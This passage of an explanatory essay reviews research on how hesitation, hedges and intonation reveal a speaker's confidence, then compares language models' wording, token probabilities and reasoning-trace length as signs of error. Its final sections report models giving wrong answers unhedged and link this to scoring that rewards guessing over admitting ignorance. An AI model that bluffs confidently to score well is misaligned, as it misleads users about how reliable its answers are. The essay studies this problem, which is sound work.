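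Listeners don't seem to need such preparation to judge an answer. The students in Tilburg could read the speakers' replies without having taken part in the quiz, including the nonanswers, where hesitation suggests that the speaker may know the answer. Most people have spent years answering questions and watching others do it, but few have had to guess from a classmate's face how well she is memorising a list. Practice probably matters more where the meaning of a delay is less familiar, such as when someone takes an exam in a subject the observer doesn't know or uses software the observer has never tried.

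### Sounding doubtful and sounding dishonest

Researchers have also used actors to study which sounds give an impression of doubt. Xiaoming Jiang and Marc Pell at McGill University had six professional actors or public speakers record statements in a confident, nearly confident, unconfident or neutral voice. Sixty listeners rated the confident voices highest, at 4.5 on average, and the unconfident ones lowest, at 2.3. The neutral voices scored 4.0, above the nearly confident ones at 3.5, so people hear a neutral voice as fairly confident. This supports Smith and Clark's argument that a plain answer implies confidence.

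Listeners quickly form an impression of how confident a speaker is. Their electrical brain activity differed between confident and unconfident voices after about 200 milliseconds, and after about 100 when the statement also began with words such as "I'm confident" or "perhaps". Women rated the two kinds of voice further apart than men did.

But actors may produce what people expect doubt to sound like, and listeners may only be recognising the stereotype. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, avoided this by making no assumptions about how certainty or dishonesty sounds. They recorded invented words and used a computer to alter the pitch, loudness and length of their parts at random. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs, each with two versions of the same word in the same voice, and chose the one that sounded more certain.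 In another session, a week before or after, they heard the same pairs and chose the one that sounded more dishonest. Subtracting the average of the rejected versions from the average of the chosen ones shows which patterns of pitch, loudness and length guided their choices.

The pattern was nearly the same for both questions. A voice sounded both doubtful and dishonest if its pitch rose towards the end, its syllables began more softly and it spoke more slowly. Its overall pitch made no difference. In 61.4% of pairs, people picked the same version as both certain and honest, where guessing would give 50%. That figure should be compared with how consistently people answered each question. When the team secretly repeated some pairs within a session, people made the same choice 69.9% of the time for certainty and 66.3% for honesty. Agreement between the two questions was therefore more than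 half as far above chance as people's agreement with themselves on either one.

Goupil and colleagues think that the pattern comes from mental effort, which slows speech and disturbs the usual fall in pitch and loudness over an utterance. Doubt takes effort, and lying is supposed to as well, although the evidence that liars consistently behave differently is mixed. In line with this idea, further experiments found that listeners perceive the pattern whatever their native language. The pattern also affected how well they remembered the words. According to *The Role of Fillers* (2010), speech disfluencies also affect how certain, how honest and how comfortable with the topic a speaker seems.

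None of this shows that listeners are right, since nobody can be right or wrong about an invented word that a computer has distorted. Listeners' habits match what speakers do only in part. Goupil and Aucouturier found that doubtful speakers do end on a rise, so listeners have good reason to hear a rise as doubt. But people in that experiment, and those learning Lithuanian words in Groningen, drew out the single words they were sure of, so a listener who takes slowness for doubt would misjudge them. Witnesses spoke faster when they were right, so taking slowness for doubt suits longer stretches of speech better.

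The pattern's link with honesty is also less stable than its link with certainty. Goupil and colleagues played two new groups of 20 people words with the pattern added at three strengths. They told one group that the speakers had been doing a task of varying difficulty, and asked how certain each speaker was. These ratings followed the strength of the pattern. They told the other group that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing, and asked whether each one was lying. These ratings did not follow the pattern's strength, and people differed a good deal in how they interpreted the same voice. In a poker game, a firm, falling voice could come from a player with good cards or from a bluffer who knows how such a player sounds.

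## When do the cues mislead, and can they be faked?

Speakers sometimes mislead listeners on purpose, as a poker player does when bluffing, but honest speakers mislead them too. Some hesitate over things they know well, which makes listeners doubt a right answer, while others give a wrong answer quickly and firmly, and listeners believe it.

### Hesitating over something you know

People who stammer usually know exactly what they want to say but have trouble getting the words out. Someone speaking a second language may know a fact but need time to find the words for it. A nervous job applicant can stumble over the dates on his own CV. The most common cause of hesitation is probably planning a long sentence.

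Extra hesitations like these make hesitation a worse sign of ignorance, but fluency remains as good a sign of knowledge. Take again a speaker who gets 70 of 100 answers right and hesitates on 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Suppose the speaker also has a stammer that interrupts half of the answers that would otherwise be fluent, right and wrong alike. The hesitation rates rise to 55% and 70%. A hesitant answer was right 37% of the time and is now right 65% of the time, which is only slightly below the speaker's average of 70%. A fluent answer is still right 78% of the time. A listener who knows about the stammer should therefore give the hesitations little weight, but can trust a fluent answer as much as before.

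Old age might have a similar effect, because older people more often fail to find a word they know. In *Nonverbal Cues of Meta-Memory Awareness in Older Adults*, Visser, Postma-Nilsenova and colleagues (2014) asked 23 Dutch people aged 70 to 95, whose carers reported no major cognitive impairment, 20 quiz questions each. Their feeling of knowing (FOK) averaged 6.79 out of 7 for right answers, 5.23 for wrong ones and 2.88 for nonanswers, close to the figures for the younger speakers in Tilburg. Answers that followed more than a second of silence had a mean FOK of 5.37, against 6.45 for the rest. For nonanswers the pattern was again reversed, with a mean of 4.32 after the longer silences and 2.66 for the rest. Forty-two students then watched 64 clips and rated the speakers' certainty at 5.39 for high-FOK answers and 2.83 for low-FOK ones, a gap almost as wide as for younger speakers.

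Older people's hesitations therefore still reflect their doubts. But every speaker in the clips gave both sure and unsure replies, so the students only had to tell one person's replies apart. The result doesn't show whether they would believe an 80-year-old less than an equally knowledgeable 20-year-old, which is the mistake to worry about if older people pause more regardless of what they are saying.

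### Polite hedges and rising statements

A pharmacist who tells a doctor "I think that dose might be a little high" may be certain that the dose is dangerous. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who developed an influential theory of politeness in the 1970s, treat hedging as one way to criticise people without threatening their standing. A doctor who mistakes the pharmacist's tact for doubt may leave the dose unchanged.

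Hedges are probably a poorer guide to what a speaker knows when the speaker has good reason to be tactful, as when correcting a superior. They were among the better signs of error in the witness interviews, but a witness describing the colour of a hat has no need for tact.

Rising intonation is ambiguous too. *Talking it up* (Tomlinson and Fox Tree, 2009) quotes a speaker who says, with a rise at the end, that she doesn't think video games make people violent. Her partner says "uh-huh", and she goes on to explain that people can separate games from reality. She may have been unsure of her claim or of whether he would accept it, but she may equally have been holding his attention until she gave her reason. Such rises are common in Australian, Canadian and southern British English.

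Tomlinson and Fox Tree recorded people describing celebrities to a partner who had to pick out the right one, and chose 48 pairs of sentences, such as "I have two children. I was the Princess of Wales." They used software to reverse the rise or fall in pitch at the end of each first sentence, so that they had both versions of it. They warned 20 students that the speakers might have muddled their facts and asked them to rate each speaker's accuracy from 1 to 7. The average was 4.68 after a rise and 4.62 after a fall, a negligible difference. Sentences that ended on a drawn-out syllable averaged 4.36 and the others 4.94, but these were different sentences and may have differed in other ways.

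Brennan and Williams, by contrast, had found that listeners gave lower ratings to answers that ended on a rise. The results probably differ because their speakers were replying to questions. Someone who ends a quiz answer on a rise has nothing to add and can only be asking whether the answer is right, whereas a rise on a volunteered statement may just mean that more is coming.

In a second experiment, another 20 students pressed a button when they heard a given word in the second sentence. They took 525 milliseconds if the first sentence had ended on a drawn-out rise and 653 if it had ended on a short one, with times for falling endings in between. Tomlinson and Fox Tree infer that a drawn-out rise directs listeners' attention to what comes next, while a short one directs it back to the statement just made, perhaps to question it. The accuracy ratings don't entirely fit this explanation,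 since sentences with a short rise scored 4.91, about as high as any.

### Do listeners allow for the cause?

Listeners could avoid many false alarms by considering why a speaker is hesitating. In *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency*, Barr and Seyfeddinipur (2010) tested whether listeners take the speaker's point of view. Ninety-two students saw pairs of abstract images and clicked on the one a recorded speaker was describing. They first heard a man or a woman give four descriptions, which made some of the images familiar. Then the woman started a new description with "um" or with a cough or sniffle, while the screen showed one familiar image and one that nobody had described.

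People have more trouble describing something for the first time, so an "um" is a reason to expect the new image. But if the man had given the earlier descriptions, both images were new to the woman, and her "um" didn't help the students choose between them. When the woman had described the earlier images, the students moved the mouse 11% of the way towards the new one after an "um", before she began her description, and only 1% after a cough or sniffle. When the man had described them, the students moved it 1% of the way after an "um" and 4% after a cough or sniffle, which didn't differ reliably. The students interpreted the "um" according to what would be difficult for the speaker, not what was new to themselves.

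Barr and Seyfeddinipur also describe a 2007 study by Jennifer Arnold and colleagues. Listeners who heard an instruction such as "click on thee uh..." expected an unusual shape, not an everyday object like an apple. They stopped expecting this if the experimenters told them that the speaker had a disorder that made everyday objects hard to recognise. But they still expected an unusual shape when a beep or a loud noise could have distracted the speaker, even though they said afterwards that the noise was distracting. The noise may have come too close to the hesitation for them to take it into account. Or, as Barr and Seyfeddinipur suggest, people don't need to say "um" to excuse a noise everybody can hear, so an "um" still points to some other trouble.

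A foreign accent seems to have a similar effect to the disorder. In a 2014 eye-tracking study, Hans Rutger Bosker and colleagues found that Dutch listeners looked towards pictures with less common names when a native speaker hesitated. Hesitations by a speaker with a strong foreign accent had little or no such effect, presumably because a non-native speaker might struggle with any word.

Listeners' beliefs about a speaker's expertise may also matter. Tomlinson and Fox Tree repeated their button-pressing experiment with 22 students who believed that the speakers had memorised their facts from cards, and 20 who believed that they were experts, such as film students talking about actors. The ending of the first sentence still affected reaction times among students who believed the facts were memorised, but had no reliable effect among those who believed the speakers were experts. The second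 group may have disregarded the speakers' delivery. But a real effect can easily go undetected with only 20 people, and analysing the groups separately can't establish that they differed.

Mouse movements, glances and reaction times show what listeners expect to hear next, not how much they believe it. The viewers at Koç University did rate speakers' knowledge, but they don't seem to have allowed for how hard it is to plan directions. Listeners seem good at allowing for a cause of hesitation they know about in advance, but they often don't know of one when the speaker is a stranger.

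### Fluent and wrong

A wrong answer given without hesitation can also mislead a listener. In *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing*, Kelley and Lindsay (1993) had people read lists of words before a general knowledge test. The lists included right answers and related wrong ones. Reading an answer beforehand, even a wrong one, made people more likely to give it on the test, and they gave it faster and with more confidence. The words came to mind easily because people had just seen them, and people took this ease as a sign that the answers were right.

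This can also happen outside a laboratory. A Dutch reader who passed a poster for an Annie M.G. Schmidt musical this morning will probably be even quicker to say, wrongly, that she drew the pictures in *Jip en Janneke*. Repetition probably has a similar effect, as it seems to have had on the witnesses whose rehearsal made them surer only of their wrong claims.

Some questions lead almost everybody to give a wrong answer without hesitation. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, sorted general knowledge questions by how readily they bring an answer to mind and, separately, by how often that answer is right, because a feeling of knowing is only as accurate as whatever comes to mind. Many people outside Australia will think of Sydney at once when asked for the country's capital. A listener who doubts one speaker and asks another may then hear the same mistake just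 as quickly. A pause could even be a good sign here, because somebody who says "Canberra" may have had to reject Sydney first.

Some overconfident speakers aren't trying to deceive anyone. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers has proposed that people sometimes deceive themselves into overconfidence because it makes them more persuasive. If he is right, some convincing delivery falls between error and deceit, since the speaker gains from the false impression but has no doubt to hide.

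### Trying to sound sure

Other speakers fake these cues deliberately. The professional actors in Jiang and Pell's study sounded confident or doubtful on request. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, asked whether ordinary people can do something similar. They had 24 people read the same favourable review of a television aloud twice, once normally and once to persuade a listener to buy it. Those who succeeded got a chance to win a $50 gift card. Each listener then heard one recording and rated the television and how confident the speaker seemed on seven-point scales.

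Two further experiments followed the same plan. In one, some speakers admitted in their script that they wanted to convince the listener. In the other, speakers wrote their own reviews of a task the listener might perform, which was to guess emotions from photographs of faces.

| Experiment | Listeners | Confidence, normal voice | Confidence, persuasive voice | Liking, normal voice | Liking, persuasive voice |
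|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television review, some marked as paid for | 713 | 5.17 | 5.51 | 5.01 | 5.17 |
| Television review, some with the aim admitted | 1,104 | 5.15 | 5.46 | 4.78 | 4.98 |
| Speakers' own reviews of a task | 1,086 | 4.71 | 5.18 | 4.51 | 4.86 |

Speakers who tried to persuade with their voices sounded more confident every time, and listeners liked the product or task slightly more, by 0.15 to 0.28 standard deviations. People liked the television less when they read that its maker had paid for the review, or heard the speaker admit to wanting to convince them, but the persuasive voice worked about as well with the warning as without it. In the last experiment, it worked even though listeners noticed that the speaker was using it to persuade them. Attempts to write more persuasively were just as easy to detect, and they didn't help.

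When trying to persuade, speakers talked louder, faster and at a higher pitch, and varied their loudness more. Only loudness and its variation were related to how much listeners liked what they heard. Raising the pitch may have been a mistake, since *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston et al., 2024) lists lower pitch among the signs of confidence. Its title also indicates that a falling pitch at the end makes people sound surer, but the speakers did not consistently change how their pitch moved there.

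The speakers also didn't pause reliably more or less often, but they were reading aloud and had no answers to search for. The experiments therefore show that untrained people can make themselves sound convinced, though how convinced a voice sounds is a weak guide to accuracy. They don't show whether someone who doesn't know an answer can hide the time spent looking for one.

### The treasure game

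Lying is a harder test, because the speaker has something to conceal and the listener is suspicious. Loy, Rohde and Corley (2018), in *Cues to Lying May be Deceptive*, had 24 pairs of strangers play a game in which treasure lay behind one of two similar pictures, such as a camel with one hump and a camel with two. The speaker could see where the treasure was and told the guesser where to look, truthfully or not. The guesser then clicked on a picture. Guessers kept the treasure they found, speakers kept the rest, and the winner of each pair got an extra pound. Unlike in many earlier experiments, the speakers chose when to lie.

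Speakers told the truth in 54% of 1,149 statements. Guessers believed 56% of the statements and judged 48% correctly, which is no better than chance.

Guessers took pauses, silent or filled, as a sign of lying, and a pause cut the odds that they believed a statement by about a third. This fits the finding that people hear much the same voice as both unsure and dishonest. But the speakers paused more when telling the truth, and the odds that a statement was true were 1.3 times higher if it contained a pause. Within 800 milliseconds of learning which picture the speaker meant, guessers were already moving the mouse towards it less decisively if the speaker had paused.

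Loy and colleagues think that speakers knew what listeners expect of a liar and controlled their speech accordingly. The speakers seem to have controlled their movements less well. They fidgeted more when lying, scratching their heads or shifting in their seats, but guessers took no notice.

The researchers coded 19 possible cues and searched for the combination that best fitted the data, an exploratory method that can pick up chance patterns. The link between pauses and truth is weak and could be due to double bluffs, in which a speaker tells the truth in the hope that the guesser won't believe it. Planning a double bluff may take more thought than a plain lie. The researchers left out two pairs because the speakers said afterwards that they had deliberately manipulated how they spoke. That was reasonable in a study of natural behaviour, but it removed the people who were most openly faking.

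The lies in this game were also easy, since the speaker only had to name the other picture. Loy and colleagues cite research by Aldert Vrij and Shara Heaven in which people hesitated more when telling complicated lies, such as inventing a reason for a theft, and less when telling simple ones. Studies of filled pauses in liars disagree, with some finding more, some fewer and some no difference. A listener therefore has little reason to treat an "um" as evidence of a lie.

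### Why the cues are still worth something

Speakers can suppress fillers, which would be useless as cues if everyone did so. Loy and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which an incentive such as money cut fillers almost to zero. Most speakers have no such incentive, and showing doubt spares them some embarrassment if they are wrong.

A liar in the treasure game knows the truth and can name the wrong picture as fast as the right one, but a person bluffing in a quiz has to search for something to say, whether or not they say "um". The only way for bluffers to be quick is to say the first thing that comes to mind, and those who do will be wrong more often. How much that matters to them depends on the consequences of being caught.

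Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) studied this with imaginary testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. A summary by the British Psychological Society describes one of their two experiments, in which people judged two witnesses to a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible, so the same error did more damage to the confident witness.

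The researchers suggest that people try to work out a source's calibration, meaning how well the source's confidence matches its accuracy. A witness who is sure and wrong casts doubt on everything else she is sure about, whereas one who was unsure about her mistake has shown that her doubts are worth listening to. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, describe this penalty as part of a commitment that speakers make when they express confidence. Speakers accept a loss of reputation, or some more direct penalty, if the message turns out to be unreliable, and this is why listeners can rely on confident messages.

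The penalty discourages bluffing because it falls mainly on people who don't know, just as faking hurts weaker senders more in the courtship model. Suppose that a speaker gains one point of credibility for each answer that sounds sure, and loses five when caught in a confident error. If listeners check every answer, a speaker who is wrong 5% of the time loses an average of 0.25 points per answer and still comes out 0.75 ahead. A guesser who is wrong 60% of the time loses an average of three points per answer, ends up two behind, and would do better to sound doubtful.

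If listeners check only one answer in ten, the guesser's average loss falls to 0.3 points, and the guesser gains overall by sounding sure. With these invented figures, listeners would have to check at least a third of the answers to remove any gain from bluffing.

### When nobody checks

In two more experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that whom people believed depended on whether each witness had been justified in being as sure as she was, not on confidence or accuracy alone. But they add that people without other information take confidence as a valid sign of being right. The witnesses lost credibility only because the experimenters revealed a mistake, much as a good cross-examination might.

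In ordinary life the mistake often stays hidden. A tourist who gets lost after following a stranger's firm directions can't go back and complain, so the stranger's reputation doesn't suffer. Speakers also risk little when they make forecasts about the distant future or give advice that the listener lacks the knowledge to assess. People depend most on a speaker's manner when they can't judge the answer themselves, which is also when they are least likely to catch a confident error.

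Speakers who convey confidence by tone alone may lose little credibility even when their error is discovered. Van Zant and Berger cite research in which people discounted confident claims from a source they knew to be biased, but were still influenced by a confident manner. One suggested reason is that it is hard to say when a tone of voice is too confident. Speakers who only sounded certain can also deny having claimed certainty, because they never said anything like "I'm certain" that others could quote later.

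## Do a language model's wording and timing show what it knows?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts answering as promptly and writes as steadily when it is wrong as when it is right, unless its developers have given it a separate reasoning stage. A quiz contestant who bluffs takes longer because they have to search for something to say.

### One token at a time

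A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose somebody asks a model who drew the pictures in *Jip en Janneke*. The model runs the question through a fixed series of calculations to get a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Fiep" might get 55% and "Annie" 40%, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The software around the model then picks either the most probable token or one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process on the longer text until it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply.

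Each round takes nearly the same amount of arithmetic whether one token has 99% of the probability or ten tokens have 10% each, so "Fiep" appears about equally fast in either case. The pace varies mostly with the length of the conversation or the number of people using the service. Some services also have a smaller model draft the next few tokens for the larger one to check, which speeds up predictable text, whether it is true or a common mistake.

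The reader sees only the token that the software picked, not how probable the alternatives were. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured how much information this leaves out. They asked a range of models short factual questions from three collections, without mentioning confidence. They trained a small program on people's ratings of hedged sentences and used it to score how sure each answer sounded. Where they could obtain a model's probabilities, they also calculated each answer's perplexity, which measures how improbable its tokens were on average. The table gives each measure's AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones.

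| Model | Questions | Wording | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | SimpleQA | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-235B | SimpleQA | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The probabilities did better in all six comparisons. They did about as well as response latency among the Groningen students (0.71 to 0.76), although recalling Lithuanian vocabulary and answering trivia are different tasks. So these models have an internal signal roughly as informative as a person's hesitation, but readers don't see it. Software developers can sometimes retrieve the probabilities, though Tao and colleagues note that commercial services usually withhold them. Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree worked nearly as well for these two models (0.67 to 0.78), but few people would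 do that with a chatbot.

Even a reader who could see the probabilities would need to treat them with care, because they are probabilities of the next token, not of a claim being true. A model may split its probability between "Fiep" and "The" only because a correct answer can begin with either, much as a humanities lecturer may say "um" while choosing among several good words. It may also give 99% to "Annie", which is wrong, and so mislead the reader as much as a witness who is certain but mistaken about the green jacket.

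### What typing removes

Some of the signs missing from a chatbot's replies are missing from any typed message. In *Why do electronic conversations seem less polite?*, Brennan and Ohaeri (1999) analysed 26 groups of three people who worked together on a memory task, either face to face or by typing. Group members gave their own recollections, accepted or corrected one another's and tried to agree. The groups who typed hedged less than those who talked, but they asked questions just as often.

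Brennan and Ohaeri attribute the difference to effort. For most people, the extra words of a hedge take more effort to type than to say, whereas marking something as a question is equally easy either way. People who seem blunt online may therefore be saving keystrokes, and their lack of hedges is weak evidence of how sure they are.

Comparing a chatbot with a person talking therefore mixes the cues lost through writing with those lost because the speaker is a language model. Writing removes the voice and makes hedges less common, whoever is writing. But people typing a reply still tend to take longer when they have to search for the answer, even though the person waiting can't tell whether that or something else, such as a phone call, caused the delay. With an ordinary language model, the link between delay and difficulty is lost too, since the time before its first word has almost nothing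 to do with how hard the question is.

The effort of typing can't explain a shortage of hedges in a model's replies, because "I think" adds only a fraction of a second. Models have also learned from vast amounts of human writing that includes hedges. Researchers can test whether models put hedges in the right places.

### Hedges in wrong answers

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, counted the hedges that models produce when nobody asks them how sure they are. The team registered its hypotheses before scoring any replies, so it could not fit them to the results. It tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once without a key detail. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

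Two of the researchers scored the replies. They counted wording such as "I think" or "might" as a hedge, but not "likely" or "generally". By this standard, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones.

The published percentages allow a reconstruction of the counts, in the same form as the invented example of the hesitant speaker.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
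|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 72 | 128 | 200 | 36% |
| Not hedged | 579 | 390 | 969 | 60% |
| All answers | 651 | 518 | 1,169 | 56% |

A hedge is worth noticing, since 36% of hedged answers were right, compared with 56% of answers overall. But hedges are rare, and only 60% of unhedged answers were right. As a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, hedging had an AUROC of 0.56, slightly better than guessing. Models differed somewhat, with Gemma 4 31B leaving 61% of its wrong answers unhedged and Nemotron 3 Super 83%.

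The incomplete questions are clearer evidence that a model's wording reveals little about what it knows. The models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, on 34% of these questions. On the rest they had to guess the detail, and their error rate was 52%, compared with 39% on complete questions. Yet they hedged their wrong answers about as often (27% compared with 22%, a difference that could easily be chance). They said which person or thing they had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

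Asking for the detail is itself a sign of doubt, and probably the most useful one these models gave. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines this sign in a different task, where a model works with a partner to place pieces and can ask a question instead of acting. It reports that models were more likely to hold back when their stated beliefs were spread over more possibilities. When they did place a piece, however, the spread of those beliefs separated wrong placements from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. Attaching a warning whenever the spread was above its median would have flagged 57–68% of the wrong placements and 41–48% of the right ones. So in this task, better wording alone would not have helped a partner much, because the models' underlying confidence was also a poor guide to whether a placement was right.

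Sadi and colleagues link the shortage of hedges to an argument by Kalai and colleagues about how developers score models. If a test gives a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is always the better strategy. The prize in the Tilburg quiz gave speakers much the same incentive. They also offered doubtful guesses, but hesitated over them, because people can choose to guess more easily than they can make themselves remember quickly.

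The 75.3% depends partly on choices the team made. Its standing instruction told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and asking for concise answers probably discouraged hedges. A stricter reader might count "likely" as a hedge, which would lower the figure. The two raters often disagreed about hedging at first, and agreed perfectly only after rereading the definitions and scoring the replies again. Fourteen of the questions came from a multiple-choice test and referred to options the models never saw, so even the complete versions had no good answer.

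### Are people's hedges any better?

The nearest human comparison is the large 2022 study of witness interviews, where each hedge lowered the odds that a claim was right by 29%. In the table above, a hedge lowers those odds by about 62%. This difference doesn't show that models hedge more honestly than witnesses. The 29% is the effect of each hedge after the researchers allowed for long pauses and stated confidence, while the 62% compares answers with any hedge to answers with none. Witnesses were also describing an assault they had seen, in sentences where "I think" is often a habit, while the models were answering trivia.

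The figures suggest that people's main advantage over language models may not be in their wording. Hedges are a weak sign of error in both people and models. But a witness's hedges come with pauses, and a person who gives one-word answers in a quiz reveals more by how long they take than by anything they say. A user who judges a chatbot's answer by how it sounds has only the hedges to go on.

### The closed models

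The most widely used models are closed, meaning their developers do not release them for download. Sadi and colleagues tested no closed models, but Tao and colleagues did in September 2025. The next table shows how well wording separated wrong answers from right ones on SimpleQA, first when the model received only the question and then when it was also told to hedge if unsure.

| Model | Question only | With instruction to hedge |
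|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The wording of GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the table, gave no indication of whether its answers were right. The wording of two smaller versions was a much better guide, probably because they more often said that they didn't know. The researchers treated such replies as answers with zero confidence, whereas Sadi's team left them out, so the two sets of AUROCs measure different things. On the other two collections, GPT-5 mini had AUROCs of only 0.54 and 0.57.

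The instruction had a large effect on Claude Sonnet 4, which could evidently mark its doubtful answers much better than it did by default. But almost nobody adds such an instruction to an everyday question.

These models are now more than a year old, and there seem to be no comparable figures for the leading closed models of late 2026. Those models answer far more questions correctly, but that doesn't show whether their wrong answers sound any different.

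### When a model takes its time

Reasoning models bring back something like response latency, because before answering they write out their reasoning in a trace that can run to thousands of words. Tokens appear at a steady pace, so a longer trace means a longer wait. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, say that users routinely wait tens of seconds for the answer to begin. The length of the trace varies with the question, so it could reveal something about what the model knows.

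In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that models write longer reasoning traces for problems on which people also take longer. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed their data to see whether extra time meant the same thing for people and models. The main test used H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that turns one grid into another and applies it to a new grid. Across the puzzles, the rank correlation between people's times and trace length was weak but positive, at 0.16 to 0.30 depending on the model. For DeepSeek-V3, which writes no trace, the correlation was −0.05.

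Wang then compared wrong attempts with right ones using a measure the paper calls a d-ratio. It is the average logarithm of the time or trace length on wrong attempts minus the same average for right attempts, divided by their standard deviation. A positive value means that wrong attempts took longer. Assuming bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, the d-ratio can be converted to an AUROC.

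| Task | People, d | Models, d | People, AUROC | Models, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (H-ARC) | −0.10 | 1.47 to 3.13 | 0.47 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Intuitive reasoning (INTUIT) | 0.07 | 0.59 to 1.42 | 0.52 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| Relational reasoning (Cortes) | −0.31 | 0.82 to 1.96 | 0.41 | 0.72 to 0.92 |

A long trace was a strong sign that a model had failed, but a long response time was almost no indication of whether a person had failed the same visual puzzles. The models' AUROCs are among the highest for any cue in speech or writing, but they make trace length look more useful than it is. The models failed most of the puzzles, and QwQ-32B got only 20 out of 400 right. Rejecting all of its answers, whatever the trace length, would have been correct 95% of the time. The figures for relational reasoning are based on five to eight errors per model.

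People's times look uninformative because two tendencies cancel out. People take longer on harder puzzles and fail them more often, as with hard quiz questions. But among people attempting the same puzzle, those who solved it spent about a quarter longer than those who didn't. Some of those who failed seem to have given up early, like the quiz speakers who said "no idea" at once. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Extra time lets people do more work on a puzzle, whereas it rarely helps them recall a name they're stuck on in a quiz.

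The models show little sign of giving up early. On the same visual puzzle, failed traces were longer than successful ones. But each model tried each puzzle only once, so this compares different models rather than one model's successful and failed attempts. The pattern was also less clear in relational reasoning, where successful traces were longer when Wang analysed the models separately from the people.

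Zhai and colleagues offer an explanation for this persistence. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding right answers, whatever the length of the trace. The team proves that no policy with a finite average length is the best one under such a reward, because another attempt at the problem can only improve the chance of success and carries no penalty. In practice, a length limit ends the trace. A person working on a puzzle has a reason to stop, because continuing takes time and effort.

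### A long trace for one model is a short one for another

The same team ran four reasoning models three times on each of 150 mathematics problems and sorted each model's 450 traces into ten equal groups by length. Two of the models had the following accuracy in each group.

| Group | DeepSeek-R1, words | DeepSeek-R1, right | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, words | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
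| Shortest | 141 | 80% | 483 | 93% |
| 2 | 192 | 91% | 652 | 100% |
| 3 | 246 | 93% | 1,013 | 89% |
| 4 | 322 | 93% | 1,674 | 78% |
| 5 | 403 | 84% | 2,043 | 76% |
| 6 | 534 | 84% | 2,412 | 76% |
| 7 | 758 | 84% | 2,901 | 71% |
| 8 | 1,359 | 80% | 3,887 | 76% |
| 9 | 2,580 | 62% | 4,961 | 69% |
| Longest | 4,525 | 44% | 8,898 | 84% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell sharply in its longest traces. Qwen3 got 97% right in its shortest fifth of traces and about three quarters after that, so a short trace was a good sign, though a very long one wasn't an especially bad sign. Zhai and colleagues describe Qwen3's accuracy as essentially flat because it was 84% even in the longest group, but this overlooks the drop after the shortest fifth. The accuracies imply an AUROC for trace length of about 0.69 in DeepSeek-R1, 0.63 in Qwen3, 0.60 in QwQ-32B and 0.70 in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

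The collapse may partly result from the method. The team limited each trace to 8,192 tokens, and an attempt that hit the limit before reaching an answer presumably counted as wrong. But the longest Qwen3 traces averaged almost 8,900 words, more than the limit should have allowed, so it may not have applied to that model.

A reasoning trace of about 2,500 words was unusually long for DeepSeek-R1, which got 62% right at that length, but ordinary for Qwen3, which got 76% right. The 10–12 second rule for police line-ups failed for the same reason. A user can treat a long wait as a warning only if they know how long that model usually takes on that kind of question.

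Much of the length of a reasoning trace also has little to do with searching for the answer. Zhai and colleagues took traces that had led to right answers, cut them off at earlier and earlier points, and made the model answer at once. On average, the models could do without 61% to 93% of the steps. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was enough for at least half of the traces.

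### "Wait" and other words of doubt

Traces are full of phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me reconsider", which look like the written equivalent of "um". Several teams have found that these phrases, or related habits, are more common when the answer is wrong. In the visual puzzles, Wang found 0.43 more such markers per 1,000 characters in wrong traces, after controlling for trace length, puzzle and model. In relational reasoning, wrong traces were more repetitive.

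In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that phrases that abandon an approach, such as "let me try another way", were more than four times as common in wrong traces as in correct ones. Longer traces have more room for such phrases, so the team also compared traces of similar length from one small model. Wrong traces still contained more repeated calculations and more remarks such as "which is impossible".

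Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often go on hedging and rechecking after their answer has settled, so a reader can't take such language as a sign that the answer is still open. They cut reasoning traces off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded the probability of that answer. The probability usually jumped at a single sentence, after which the answer stayed the same. The jump came after 13–23% of the trace in a Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b.

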